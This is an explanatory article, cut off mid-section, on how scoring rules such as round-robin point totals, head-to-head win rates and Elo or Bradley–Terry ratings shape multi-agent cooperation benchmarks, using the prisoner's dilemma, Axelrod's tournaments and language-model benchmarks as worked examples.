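# How to score multi-agent benchmarks that test cooperation among AI agents

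## Mixed-motive games and the parts of a benchmark score

A multi-agent benchmark is a standard test in which AI agents play games with one another and a scoring rule turns the results into comparable numbers. The participating agents form the field, and a match is one complete encounter between particular agents, often many rounds of the same game. Researchers use these benchmarks partly to measure how well agents cooperate. The choice of scoring rule is especially important when testing cooperation, because an agent can outscore its opponent in a match while both score far lower than they could have by working together.

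### Common interest, conflict and the games in between

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts games by how one player's payoff changes with another's. In a game of pure common interest, whatever raises one player's payoff raises everyone's, as in the card game Hanabi, where all players share one score. In a game of pure conflict, one player's gain is always another's loss, as in chess, Go or two-player poker. The textbook form of pure conflict is the zero-sum game, in which the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome.

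Mixed-motive games cover the wide range between pure common interest and pure conflict. The players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, so all can gain or lose together, but each can also gain at the others' expense. The economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced the term, described "the mixture of mutual dependence and conflict, of partnership and competition". *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) quotes this phrase to clarify that the mixture is in the relation between the players, not in confusion about what they want.

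*VS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, counts a game as mixed-motive if the players' rewards are neither identical nor zero-sum. Read literally, this definition is too broad. It includes a game in which two players always divide ten points between them, even though every point one player gains is a point the other loses. The definition that Dafoe and colleagues use, based on the direction in which players' rewards move, avoids this problem.

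Mixed motives are the normal case. Dafoe and colleagues point out that if two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, 144 distinct games are possible, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. With a third player, at least two of the three usually have a reason to work together. Machine-learning research has nonetheless leaned towards conflict. In a rough keyword count by Dafoe and colleagues, around 10–15% of the citations of multi-agent work in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers went to conflict games, compared with 2% in economics papers. One possible reason, according to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is that zero-sum games are more dramatic, with a clear winner and loser. They are also easier to score, because a player can earn more points only at the opponent's expense, whereas in a mixed-motive game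 a player can earn more without doing better than the other player.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard small example is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the name and the story of two prisoners come from Albert Tucker, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* recounts. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect, and receive these points (the row player's first):

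| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional letters: T = 5, the temptation to defect against a cooperator; R = 3, the reward for mutual cooperation; P = 1, the punishment for mutual defection; and S = 0, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating while the other player defects.

Two conditions make the game a prisoner's dilemma. The first is T > R > P > S. A player then scores more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of 3. The second is 2R > T + S, which means that players who take turns exploiting each other average less than players who always cooperate (2.5 points a round instead of 3). The second condition is the useful one for scoring because it ensures that steady cooperation gives a pair the highest total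 it can reach, and results can be compared against that fixed maximum.

A self-interested player has no reason to cooperate if the game is played only once. Repeating the game can create a reason, because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. But if the players know which round is last, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If they don't know when the game will end, this argument fails because it depends on a known last round.

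In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) uses a number w between 0 and 1 for the worth of the next round relative to the present one. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and always defects after that. Cooperating throughout is then worth R + wR + w²R + …, or R/(1 − w). Defecting from the start is worth T once and P in every later round, or T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperating does at least as well as defecting when w is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is one half for the payoffs above. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible, but far from certain. If both players always defect, neither has a reason to change, because a player who cooperated alone would only lose points.

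### Four strategies and one match

A strategy is a complete rule for what to do after any history of play. Four simple ones are enough for a worked example:

- AllC cooperates in every round.
- AllD defects in every round.
- TFT, short for tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.
- Grim cooperates until the opponent's first defection and then always defects.

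Tit-for-tat (TFT) and Grim play differently only against an opponent that defects and later returns to cooperating. TFT resumes cooperating one round after the opponent does, while Grim keeps defecting.

Suppose AllD plays TFT for 200 rounds, the length Axelrod used in his first computer tournament. None of the four rules depends on how many rounds remain, so the known end does not affect how they play. In round 1, AllD defects while TFT cooperates, so AllD scores 5 points and TFT scores 0. From round 2 on, TFT copies the defection, and each player scores 1 point in each of the remaining 199 rounds. AllD finishes with 204 points and TFT with 199. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, give two reference scores for comparison, 600 points each if both players always cooperate and 200 each if both always defect.

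AllD finished ahead, 204 to 199, but neither did well, since each score is about a third of 600. Together they earned 403 points out of a possible 1,200.

AllD won the match, but TFT came much closer to the most that any strategy could have earned against the same opponent. The maximum against AllD is 200, earned by defecting every time, and TFT fell one point short of it. The maximum against TFT is 602, earned by cooperating for 199 rounds and defecting in the last. AllD missed that by 398 points, or about two thirds of the maximum.

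### Why no yardstick stands apart from the field

Dafoe and colleagues explain that in two-player zero-sum games, the minimax solution (the play that secures the best result against the most damaging opponent) coincides with the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Standard methods can compute this solution efficiently, and it comes with a worst-case guarantee. An evaluator can therefore judge an agent by the result it secures against the opponent most able to hurt it, regardless of who else entered.

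Ranking strategies by their guaranteed minimum score puts AllD first in a 200-round prisoner's dilemma. AllD is guaranteed 200 points against any opponent, TFT and Grim 199, and AllC none. Axelrod explains the problem with this approach by comparing the game to chess. A chess master can safely plan for the most feared reply, but a player who does the same in the prisoner's dilemma will expect defection, defect in turn, and provoke the punishment that the plan was meant to limit.

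Other universal standards fail too. Axelrod proves that if the future matters enough, no strategy is best regardless of what the other player uses. The proof needs only two opponents, AllD and Grim. The best course is always to defect against AllD but, when the last round isn't known, never to defect against Grim. A player who can't tell which of them it faces will make a first move that is wrong against one of them. Over 200 rounds, opening with cooperation loses 1 point against AllD, while opening with defection against Grim limits the player to 204 points, compared with 600 for steady cooperation. How much each mistake should count still depends on how many opponents of each type are in the field, which the rules of the game don't specify.

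The same holds more broadly for general-sum games, in which payoffs need not add up to zero. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who benchmark language models in such games in *CoopEval*, therefore say that one can measure an agent's performance only relative to a population of agents.

### Five choices inside a score

Rapoport and colleagues separate three decisions in designing a tournament: the format, the criterion of success and the population of contestants. A benchmark score can be divided slightly further, into five parts.

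1. *The game and its payoffs.* Small changes in the numbers can matter even when the dilemma survives them. Raising T from 5 to 5.9 breaks neither condition, yet it gives AllD 180 more points in a 200-round match against AllC.
2. *Who meets whom.* In a round-robin every agent meets every other the same number of times; in a knockout the losers drop out. The organiser also decides whether to include self-matches, in which an agent plays a copy of itself. A different design scores one focal agent at a time and surrounds it with background partners, agents that the organiser supplies and does not rank.
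3. *What the organiser records from a match.* This may be each agent's absolute payoff, meaning its own points whatever the opponent earned, or only who finished ahead. It may also be a figure for the group. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) mentions the sum of all rewards and, after the philosopher John Rawls, the reward of the worst-off agent. For AllD against TFT these are 403 and 199.
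4. *How the matches combine.* Points can go into a total or an average. Wins can go into a head-to-head win rate, the share of matches in which an agent earns more than its opponent. Sports leagues have their own conversions: chess tournaments give one point for a win and half for a draw, while the English Premier League gives three and one, then separates level teams by goal difference and after that by goals scored. More elaborate methods compute a rating, a single number per agent, from the whole table of results.
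5. *What the organiser publishes or rewards.* A table of every pairing lets readers apply a criterion of their own. A ranked list has already applied one, and a prize for the top place gives contestants a reason to build their agents around it.

An organiser can change any one of these five parts without changing the others, so two benchmarks that use the same game may still measure different things. A difference in any of the five may explain why an agent ranks first on one benchmark and near the bottom on another.

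### Three kinds of contestant

Much of the older work on these choices used hand-written strategies, which are fixed rules like the four above. They are convenient to study because the Axelrod library, a software package for running such tournaments, contains more than 230 of them, and because a match between two rules with no random element always has the same result. For example, AllD beats TFT by 204 to 199 every time.

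An agent that learns by reinforcement plays many practice games and shifts towards whatever has raised its reward, so its behaviour in a match depends partly on the partners it practised with. Cross-play, which matches agents with others built or trained separately, can therefore test an agent in situations that its practice did not cover. In 2020 *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* described the effects of varied partners as little studied in mixed-motive games, although earlier work had examined them in games of pure conflict and pure common interest.

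Agents built on language models are also learned agents, but they usually have not trained on the game they are playing. They read the rules as text and reply in text. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) observes that this gives them an open-ended set of possible moves, such as negotiating, explaining or promising where the rules permit it. The same model can play many different games, whereas someone has to write or train the other kinds of agent for each one. But less stays fixed with a language model, because one that samples its replies may play the same match differently on a second run, and the wording of its instructions becomes part of the test. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. An instruction to beat the opponent would have set a different task, even with the same payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma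 is also so widely discussed that a model has probably met it in its training text, so good play may partly reflect recall.

Anyone scoring cooperation among AI agents therefore has to ask what each scoring rule measures and what kind of agent it encourages developers to build. These questions matter most for the two common rules, total points across a round-robin and the share of opponents an agent outscores. Another open question is whether what researchers learned about these rules from hand-written strategies still holds for learned agents.

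## Total points in a round-robin, and what they depend on

To rank agents by total points, an organiser draws up a round-robin schedule, with or without self-matches. A tournament among four agents has six matches, or ten with self-matches. An agent's total is the sum of the points it earns in all its matches, and the agent with the highest total ranks first. Some organisers divide the total by the number of matches or rounds, which allows comparison between tournaments of different lengths. This doesn't change the ranking as long as all agents play the same number of rounds.

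Axelrod writes V(A|B) for the score strategy A gets when it plays strategy B. A's total is the sum of V(A|B) over every B in the field. This sum doesn't include B's points, so an agent's total doesn't fall just because its partner does well. But the total depends on which opponents are in the field, and a different field can change which agent ranks first.

### Four strategies in a round-robin

AllC, AllD, TFT and Grim are enough to show this. Each row below gives one strategy's points from 200 rounds against the strategy in each column, followed by its totals.

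| | AllC | AllD | TFT | Grim | Total without self-match | Total with self-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AllC** | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| **AllD** | 1,000 | 200 | 204 | 204 | 1,408 | 1,608 |
| **TFT** | 600 | 199 | 600 | 600 | 1,399 | 1,999 |
| **Grim** | 600 | 199 | 600 | 600 | 1,399 | 1,999 |

Without self-matches, AllD ranks first, 9 points ahead of TFT and Grim. It earns 400 points more than TFT against AllC and 396 fewer against Grim, and it outscores TFT by 5 in the match between them.

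Including self-matches moves AllD from first place to last. Two copies of TFT earn 600 points each and two copies of AllD earn 200 each, so AllD loses 400 points relative to TFT. Without self-matches, removing AllC from the field also puts AllD last, with 408 points against 799 each for TFT and Grim, because AllC is the only agent that AllD can exploit for a whole match.

Each strategy played the same way in all of these tournaments, and only the list of matches changed. A total therefore depends on the other entrants as well as the agent, and "AllD scored 1,408" means little without their names.

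Whether to include self-matches depends on what the score is supposed to predict. If many people will use the winning agent, copies of it will meet. Axelrod makes a similar point when he compares his tournaments with evolution, where an animal can meet another that uses the same rule. If an agent will only ever meet other people's designs, its score against itself is irrelevant. The choice matters less in a large field, where the self-match is a small part of the total.

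### Axelrod's two tournaments

The best-known use of total points is a pair of computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. For the first, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980), he recruited mainly experts in game theory, who sent 14 entries. He added RANDOM, a program that cooperates or defects with equal probability. Under the announced rules, each match lasted 200 rounds and each program also played itself. Rapoport and colleagues point out that contestants were also told to maximise their points across all 15 matches, with no mention of winning individual matches. Axelrod ran the round-robin five times to make the scores more stable.

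Anatol Rapoport's TFT was the simplest entry and ranked first, averaging 504.5 points a match. An entry by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi came second with 500.4. The top eight entries were all "nice", Axelrod's term for entries that are never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few rounds. They earned about 600 points a match against one another. Their overall means ran from 472 to 504, while the best of the other entries averaged 401.

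*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports on the second tournament, whose 62 entrants could draw on the results of the first. Adding RANDOM brought the total to 63 programs. To prevent contestants from planning around a known last round, Axelrod announced only that each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last. But he drew five match lengths in advance (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds) and used them for every pair. They average 151 rounds, so steady mutual cooperation earned an average of 453 points a match. TFT narrowly came first again, with 434.73 points a match against 433.88 for Danny Champion's entry.

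The results of Tit for Two Tats show how much the field changed between Axelrod's first and second tournaments. This strategy defects only after its opponent has defected twice in a row. Axelrod calculated that it would have averaged 532 points in the first tournament, well ahead of TFT. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it finished 24th. The new field included programs such as Tester, which defects in the first round to check whether its opponent retaliates. If the opponent does not, Tester soon starts defecting every other round. It never defects twice in a row against such an opponent, so Tit for Two Tats never retaliates and averages about 1.5 points a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

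### How weak entrants can choose the winner

In the first tournament, the eight nice entries earned nearly the same scores against one another, so their ranking depended on how they scored against the other seven programs. Axelrod called two of those seven "kingmakers" because they largely determined the order at the top, though they themselves finished ninth (James Graaskamp's entry) and tenth (Leslie Downing's).

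Downing's program estimated how likely its opponent was to cooperate after a cooperation and after a defection, then chose whatever would earn it the most points in the long run according to those estimates. It began by assuming that the opponent did not respond to its moves, so it defected in the first two rounds. Most of the nice entries reacted in ways that led to low scores, and six of them earned between 158 and 309 points. TFT earned 597 and Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry 601, because their reactions led the program to estimate that defecting would earn it fewer points than cooperating. Against Graaskamp's entry, TFT again earned 597, while none of the other nice entries earned more than 433.

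The agents play each pairing separately, so removing an entrant only removes one column of scores and leaves the rest as they were. Subtracting the kingmakers' columns from the score table that Rapoport and colleagues print gives these results:

| Field | Highest total | TFT's total | TFT's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 programs | TFT, 7,568 | 7,568 | 1 |
| Without Graaskamp | Tideman and Chieruzzi, 7,197 | 6,971 | 2 |
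| Without Downing | Rudy Nydegger, 7,130 | 6,971 | 2 |
| Without both | Rudy Nydegger, 6,697 | 6,374 | 8 |

Without both kingmakers, TFT would have finished behind every other nice entry. Its victory still reflected a real skill that most of its rivals lacked, which was getting a difficult partner to cooperate. But how many points this skill earned depended on how many partners of that kind happened to enter.

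Rapoport and colleagues raise a related objection, that success under this criterion depends partly on matches the agent didn't play in. TFT's 597 points against Graaskamp decided first place only because Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry earned 310 in a match of its own. Rapoport and colleagues also divided the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent each group's winner to a final round-robin. Over all 756,756 possible divisions, TFT reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11.0% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry won 30.0%, and one by William Stein and Amnon Rapoport won 24.8%. (Amnon Rapoport is also the first author of this re-analysis, and is not the Rapoport who submitted TFT.) TFT would have benefited from meeting the kingmakers in the final, but they seldom reached it.

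Axelrod himself examined how much the second tournament's ranking depended on which programs were entered. He found that an entry's points against just five of the programs explained 96% of the variation in final scores. He then recalculated the ranking six times, each time giving five times as much weight to one of these programs or to the part of the scores they left unexplained. TFT came first in five of the six recalculated rankings and second in the other, behind an entry that had originally ranked 49th.

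This is decent evidence that TFT's win did not depend on the exact mix of entries, though all six variants draw on the same 63 programs. In a review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the game theorist Ken Binmore cites simulations by Linster in which high-scoring strategies become more common from one generation to the next. When Linster systematically varied the starting shares of the 63 programs, TFT ended as the most common strategy only about a quarter of the time. When he started instead from the 26 strategies that a machine with at most two internal states can play, Grim made up more than half of the final population from a wide variety of starting points. These simulations measure survival over many generations rather than points in one round-robin, but they test a much wider range of mixes of strategies than Axelrod did.

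### The second tournament, 25,000 times over

Axelrod's tournament code is lost, but the programs that contestants submitted to the second tournament survive. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the Fortran programs running again with minimal changes and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, using the original five match lengths. Many of the programs make random choices, so the results vary from run to run.

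On average TFT still ranks first, with 2.878 points a round, just ahead of Otto Borufsen's entry with 2.861. But TFT won only about 63% of the individual runs. Borufsen's entry won about 31% (the article's discussion says 35%, which doesn't match its text and table), and seven other programs won the rest. Axelrod's published result was a single run of this kind, so with different random numbers he would have announced another winner more than a third of the time.

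Champion's entry, which originally came second, fell to 12th. Knight and colleagues found a bug in its code, a counter that did not reliably reset between matches, and used a corrected version. They could not tell whether the bug had affected the 1980 ranking.

Self-matches made little difference to the result. TFT stayed first with or without them, and the other ranks moved only slightly. An entry's rank differed from Axelrod's published one by an average of 1.6 places with self-matches and 1.9 without. The self-match had more effect in the four-strategy example, where it was one of each agent's four matches. Here it was one of 63, and most submissions earned the same 453 points from it because 39 of the 62 were nice.

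Knight and colleagues then asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more entries. They took 209 strategies from the Axelrod library that were not in the original field and separately added every possible group of one, two, three or four, which made almost 79 million fields. The table shows how often each of the two leading programs came first.

| Strategies added | TFT first | Borufsen's entry first |
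|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 71.7% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 36.6% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 21.7% |

The article describes the 85% for one newcomer as a substantial increase in TFT's chances, but the comparison with 63% is doubtful. The 63% is a share of single runs, so it includes the effect of luck. The percentages in the table are shares of fields, scored from matches that Knight and colleagues repeated 250 times for each match length, so much of the luck has probably averaged out. The jump at four newcomers is also hard to explain.

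What is clear is that the newcomers rarely won. No strategy added on its own came first in any of the 209 fields, and yet Borufsen's entry won 31 of them. Even with four newcomers, the original programs won 98% of the time. The added strategies mostly acted as kingmakers, tipping the result towards one or the other of two programs that were already close. (In a far larger field of 272 strategies, TFT no longer ranked near the top.)

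Noise had a much larger effect. When each move had a 1% chance of being flipped, TFT fell to 28th, and a program that had originally ranked 47th won. The share of cooperative moves across the tournament dropped from 75% to 65%. Knight and colleagues caution that this is not entirely fair to the contestants, many of whom would have written more forgiving programs if they had expected errors.

One accidental defection can greatly reduce both players' scores. Suppose two copies of TFT cooperate for 100 rounds and one then defects by accident in round 101. The other retaliates a round later, the first retaliates in turn, and the two alternate until the end, finishing with 550 points each instead of 600. After the same slip, two copies of Grim finish with 403 each, because after one retaliation neither cooperates again. Two copies of AllC are barely affected, with 602 for the copy that slipped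 and 597 for the other. TFT and Grim have identical totals in the noiseless round-robin only because no strategy there defects and then returns to cooperation.

Other noisy tournaments give mixed results for TFT. Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a program would misread its opponent's previous move, and TFT won again. Player's *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* describes a noisy tournament at Stanford in 1991 in which TFT came eighth of 13. The tournaments had different entrants and different kinds of error, so these results can't isolate the effect of noise. They do mean that an organiser who expects agents to make mistakes in use has to include mistakes in the test.

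### What points register, and repairs for their weaknesses

The main strength of absolute payoff is that it reflects mutual gain and mutual loss. Two agents that always cooperate score 600 points each, while two that always defect score 200 each, though both pairs finish tied. If every agent in a field learns to cooperate better, every total can rise. Axelrod could therefore compare his two tournaments as well as the programs in them. Both used the same game, and entrants averaged 2.10 points a round in the first and 2.60 in the second.

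However, an agent can get a high total without cooperating. AllD never cooperates, yet it ranks first among the four strategies when self-matches are excluded. It gets 1,000 of its 1,408 points from its match against AllC, which earns nothing in that match. Reporting both agents' points for each match makes this visible.

A full table of pairings also lets readers check how much the totals depend on the field. They can remove entrants or give some opponents more weight without replaying any matches, as in the kingmaker calculation. The organiser can also report how often an agent ranks first across many plausible fields. It still helps to recruit a varied field, because recalculation can't add opponents that nobody entered.

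The payoff values can decide the ranking too. Lowering T from 5 to 4.9 leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, but it cuts AllD's total without self-matches from 1,408 to 1,387.8. TFT and Grim keep their 1,399 and move ahead. Rapoport and colleagues cite a long series of simulations by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners. An organiser can guard against this by scoring the tournament under several sets of payoffs. For the four simple strategies, the organiser can just rescore the recorded moves, because their moves don't depend on the payoffs. A program like Downing's chooses its moves by calculating expected points, so the organiser has to rerun its matches.

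Repeating a tournament reduces the effect of luck on the scores. Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a tournament of 176 strategies, 53 of them with a random element, 50,000 times, and TFT never won. This is practical for short programs but expensive for agents built on language models. With fewer repetitions, an organiser can at least publish the spread of scores and treat agents as tied when the gap between them is smaller than the variation from run to run. TFT's lead of 0.85 points in Axelrod's second tournament, based on one set of five games per pair, could well count as a tie.

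The last difficulty arises when a benchmark adds up points from several games. A game with payoffs ten times as large counts ten times as much towards the total, even though multiplying every payoff by ten does not change the order of the agents within that game. The usual fix is to rescale each game, for instance so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. On that scale, Axelrod's two fields averaged 0.55 and 0.80.

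Even after rescaling, some games affect the total more than others. Rapoport and colleagues discuss a prisoner's dilemma with T = 50, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −50. After rescaling, defecting against a cooperator is worth 25.5 in that game and 2 in the conventional one, so each such defection counts almost 13 times as much. A combined total is easier to interpret when the organiser also publishes the score for each game.

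## Head-to-head wins, and what they leave out

The other common rule, the head-to-head win rate, ranks agents by the share of matches they win, whatever the margin. Some benchmarks count a draw as half a win, and others count it as zero. Chess and most team sports rank contestants in roughly this way, but in a prisoner's dilemma, winning matches has little to do with earning points.

### What a win records

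The gap between two players changes only in rounds where exactly one of them defects. When both cooperate, each gains R, and when both defect, each gains P, so the gap stays the same. A player who defects alone gains T while the other gains S, which moves the gap by T − S, or 5 points with the usual payoffs. Over a whole match between A and B:

A's points − B's points = (T − S) × (rounds in which only A defected − rounds in which only B defected)

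Including the rounds of mutual defection in both counts doesn't change the difference between them, so the second bracket also equals A's total defections minus B's, and the player who defected more often wins.

R and P no longer appear in the formula. Two players who always cooperate finish 600–600, and two who always defect finish 200–200. Both results count as draws, even though they are the highest and lowest joint totals a pair can reach.

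TFT can never win a match. Each of its defections copies one that its opponent made a round earlier, so it can't defect more often than the opponent does. If the opponent defects in the last round, TFT ends with one fewer defection and loses by 5 points. Otherwise it draws. AllD can never lose, because it defects every round and no opponent can defect more often.

In the four-strategy round-robin without self-matches, the results are:

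| | Wins | Draws | Losses | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AllD** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,408 |
| **TFT** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1,399 |
| **Grim** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1,399 |
| **AllC** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1,200 |

AllC lost to AllD by 1,000 to 0, while TFT lost to AllD by 204 to 199, yet AllC and TFT have the same win-loss record. AllD ranks first on both points and wins, but its lead in wins is much more secure. Removing AllC or including self-matches drops AllD to last on points, but in either case it still has the most wins.

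Adding up margins, as football does with goal difference, would separate AllC (−1,000) from TFT (−5). But R and P also cancel out of a margin, because both players receive the same payoff in those rounds, and AllD would lead with +1,010.

### From wins to ratings

A plain win rate compares agents fairly only if they all face the same opponents. *LLMArena* (2024), an early benchmark for language models in multi-agent games, criticises win rates for not accounting for opponents' strength. Rating systems correct for this by giving more credit for beating a strong agent than a weak one.

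The best known is the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If A has rating a and B has rating b, A's expected score is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score, E, of ½, and a lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or about 91%. After the match, A's rating changes by K × (actual score − E), where the constant K sets the size of the step, and B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

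The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each agent a positive strength. If A has strength p and B has strength q, A beats B with probability p/(p + q). Setting each strength to 10^(rating/400) turns this into Elo's formula. Elo adjusts the ratings after each match, while a Bradley–Terry fit finds the strengths that make all the results, taken together, most probable.

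In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) use a Bradley–Terry fit to rate ten language models on 18 competitive games. They prefer it to match-by-match Elo partly because the order of the matches doesn't affect the result. Most games also had only six matches per pair of models, too few for Elo's updates to settle.

Suppose the four strategies all start with an Elo rating of 1,000, K is 32, and AllD plays AllC, TFT and Grim in that order before the others meet. After one round-robin, AllD has about 1,046 and the other three have 984 or 985. The slight differences among those three come only from the order of play. AllC loses to AllD by a wide margin and TFT by a narrow one, but the two defeats lower their ratings by almost the same amount. If the tournament repeats, AllD keeps winning, and its lead grows to 400 points after roughly 15 round-robins and 800 after roughly 140.

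A Bradley–Terry fit has the same problem. If the other three strategies have strength 1, the probability that AllD wins all three of its matches is 0.42 when its strength is 3, 0.75 when it is 10 and 0.97 when it is 100. A higher strength always fits the results better, so the best-fitting rating for AllD is infinite. Adding a penalty for large values, as He and colleagues do, keeps the ratings finite. An unbeaten agent's lead then depends partly on the size of the penalty the organiser chooses.

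In a complete round-robin, a plain Bradley–Terry fit always ranks agents in the same order as their win totals, counting a draw as half a win. The fit is useful when schedules are uneven, but it can't recover information missing from the win record.

The same goes for TrueSkill, a rating system built for matching players in competitive games. It models each agent's skill as a bell curve and updates the curve's mean and spread based on the order in which players finish. It handles teams and matches with more than two players, which makes it popular for large online contests. *TextArena* (2025), a platform with more than 57 text-based games, uses it for its public leaderboard. Every model starts with a mean of 25 and a spread of 25/3.

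### Wins and points in the same tournament

In football, teams that score many goals also tend to win many matches, so it would be reasonable to expect points and wins to agree at least roughly in the prisoner's dilemma. Rapoport and colleagues checked by counting the wins in Axelrod's first tournament, leaving out self-matches. These are some of the 15 programs:

| Program | Average points | Rank by points | Wins out of 14 | Rank by wins |
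|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 504 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 3 | 1 | 13.5 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 6 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Feld | 328 | 11 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Joss | 304 | 12 | 12 | 1 |

The rank correlation between points and wins across all 15 programs was −0.103, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 exactly reversed ones. With so few programs, this is indistinguishable from no relationship. (The article's text names Scott Feld's entry as the one with 12 wins. The scores in its own table give Feld 10 and Johann Joss 12, and the published correlation matches that count.)

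They found a stronger negative correlation, −0.45, in a 2004 tournament of 223 programs, which used the same payoffs but added random errors to the moves. Many contestants entered several programs, so the 223 entries were not all independent designs. Still, neither tournament supports using wins as a stand-in for points.

Joss's program shows that a player can win matches while earning few points. It plays like TFT, except that it defects about one time in ten after its opponent has cooperated. Against TFT, these extra defections set off retaliation until both players were defecting nearly all the time. Joss won that match 230 to 225, but steady cooperation would have given each player 600. In eight of its 12 wins, it finished ahead by 14 points or fewer and earned between 214 and 286 points.

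TFT drew seven matches and lost seven, but it could finish last by wins and first by points because it lost those seven by a total of only 29 points.

The entries by Tideman and Chieruzzi and by Stein and Rapoport did well by both measures. Their scores fit a pattern of cooperating with other nice programs until the last two rounds and then defecting in both. Against TFT, this pattern wins 600–595, with almost no loss to either side. Each entry got six of its wins by small margins against nice programs.

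This also helps explain why TFT seldom won the two-stage tournaments that Rapoport and colleagues simulated, in which group winners met in a final. The finalists were mostly nice programs that cooperated with one another until near the end, so a late defection could decide the final even though it was scored on points. TFT won about 26% of the finals it reached, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry won nearly three quarters of its finals. Rapoport and colleagues also ran a round-robin among just the eight nice programs. Stein and Rapoport's entry came first and TFT tied for last, but the printed scores for first and last differed by only 5 points out of nearly 4,800.

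### Strategies that stay ahead of every opponent

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that can stay ahead of an opponent while still letting it gain something from cooperating. These are known as zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the mathematical proof. They look only at the previous round and cooperate with a fixed probability after each of its four possible outcomes. With the right probabilities, a player can force a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the opponent does. An extortionate strategy forces this one:

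own average − P = χ × (opponent's average − P), with χ greater than 1

With χ = 3, the extortioner gains three points above the mutual-defection score for every point its opponent gains above it. One strategy that achieves this cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone and 0 after mutual defection. Against AllC, it averages about 3.73 points a round, while AllC averages about 1.91. AllC still scores more than it would by always defecting, because both players would then average 1.

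This doesn't work against TFT. TFT can never fall more than 5 points behind, so the two players' average scores per round must converge over a long match. The equation allows equal averages only if both are 1, the score for mutual defection.

Adding this extortioner to the four-strategy field gives the following results. The totals are averages over 200-round matches, excluding self-matches, and the extortioner cooperates in round 1.

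| | Usual record (wins–draws–losses) | Average total points |
|---|---|---|
| **AllD** | 4–0–0 | 1,616 |
| **TFT** | 0–2–2 | 1,615 |
| **Grim** | 0–2–2 | 1,613 |
| **AllC** | 0–2–2 | 1,584 |
| **Extortioner** | 3–0–1 | 1,379 |

The extortioner is second by wins and last by points, more than 200 behind AllC, which it beats by about 744 to 384. It loses most of its potential points against TFT and Grim, where it soon ends up in mutual defection and scores around 220 instead of 600. (It beats Grim in about 73% of matches, so its record varies a little.)

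Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found a similar split between wins and points in 2012, when they entered zero-determinant strategies in a tournament modelled on Axelrod's. An extortionate strategy was among the leaders in matches won but not in points. A generous zero-determinant strategy scored the most points. This kind of strategy bears the larger share of any loss when the pair falls short of mutual cooperation, so in the long run it can't outscore any opponent.

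A year later, Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze studied zero-determinant strategies in simulated evolution, where success depends on points. Strategies that won their direct contests could still die out, because as they became more common they played each other more often and scored poorly in those games. They could avoid this if they were able to recognise one another and cooperate.

### Win rates in language-model benchmarks

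Benchmark designers were using win rates to score language models in mixed-motive games by 2023. *MAgÏC* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) put each tested model in games with opponents that all ran on GPT-4. In its prisoner's dilemma, three players played five rounds, and the player with the highest total won. In its public good game, players chose how much to pay into a pool that the organiser multiplied and shared out equally, and the player who ended with the most won. But in a third game, where airlines negotiated how to split a fee, a "win" meant that everyone reached an agreement. The headline win rate averaged these results with those from two hidden-role games.

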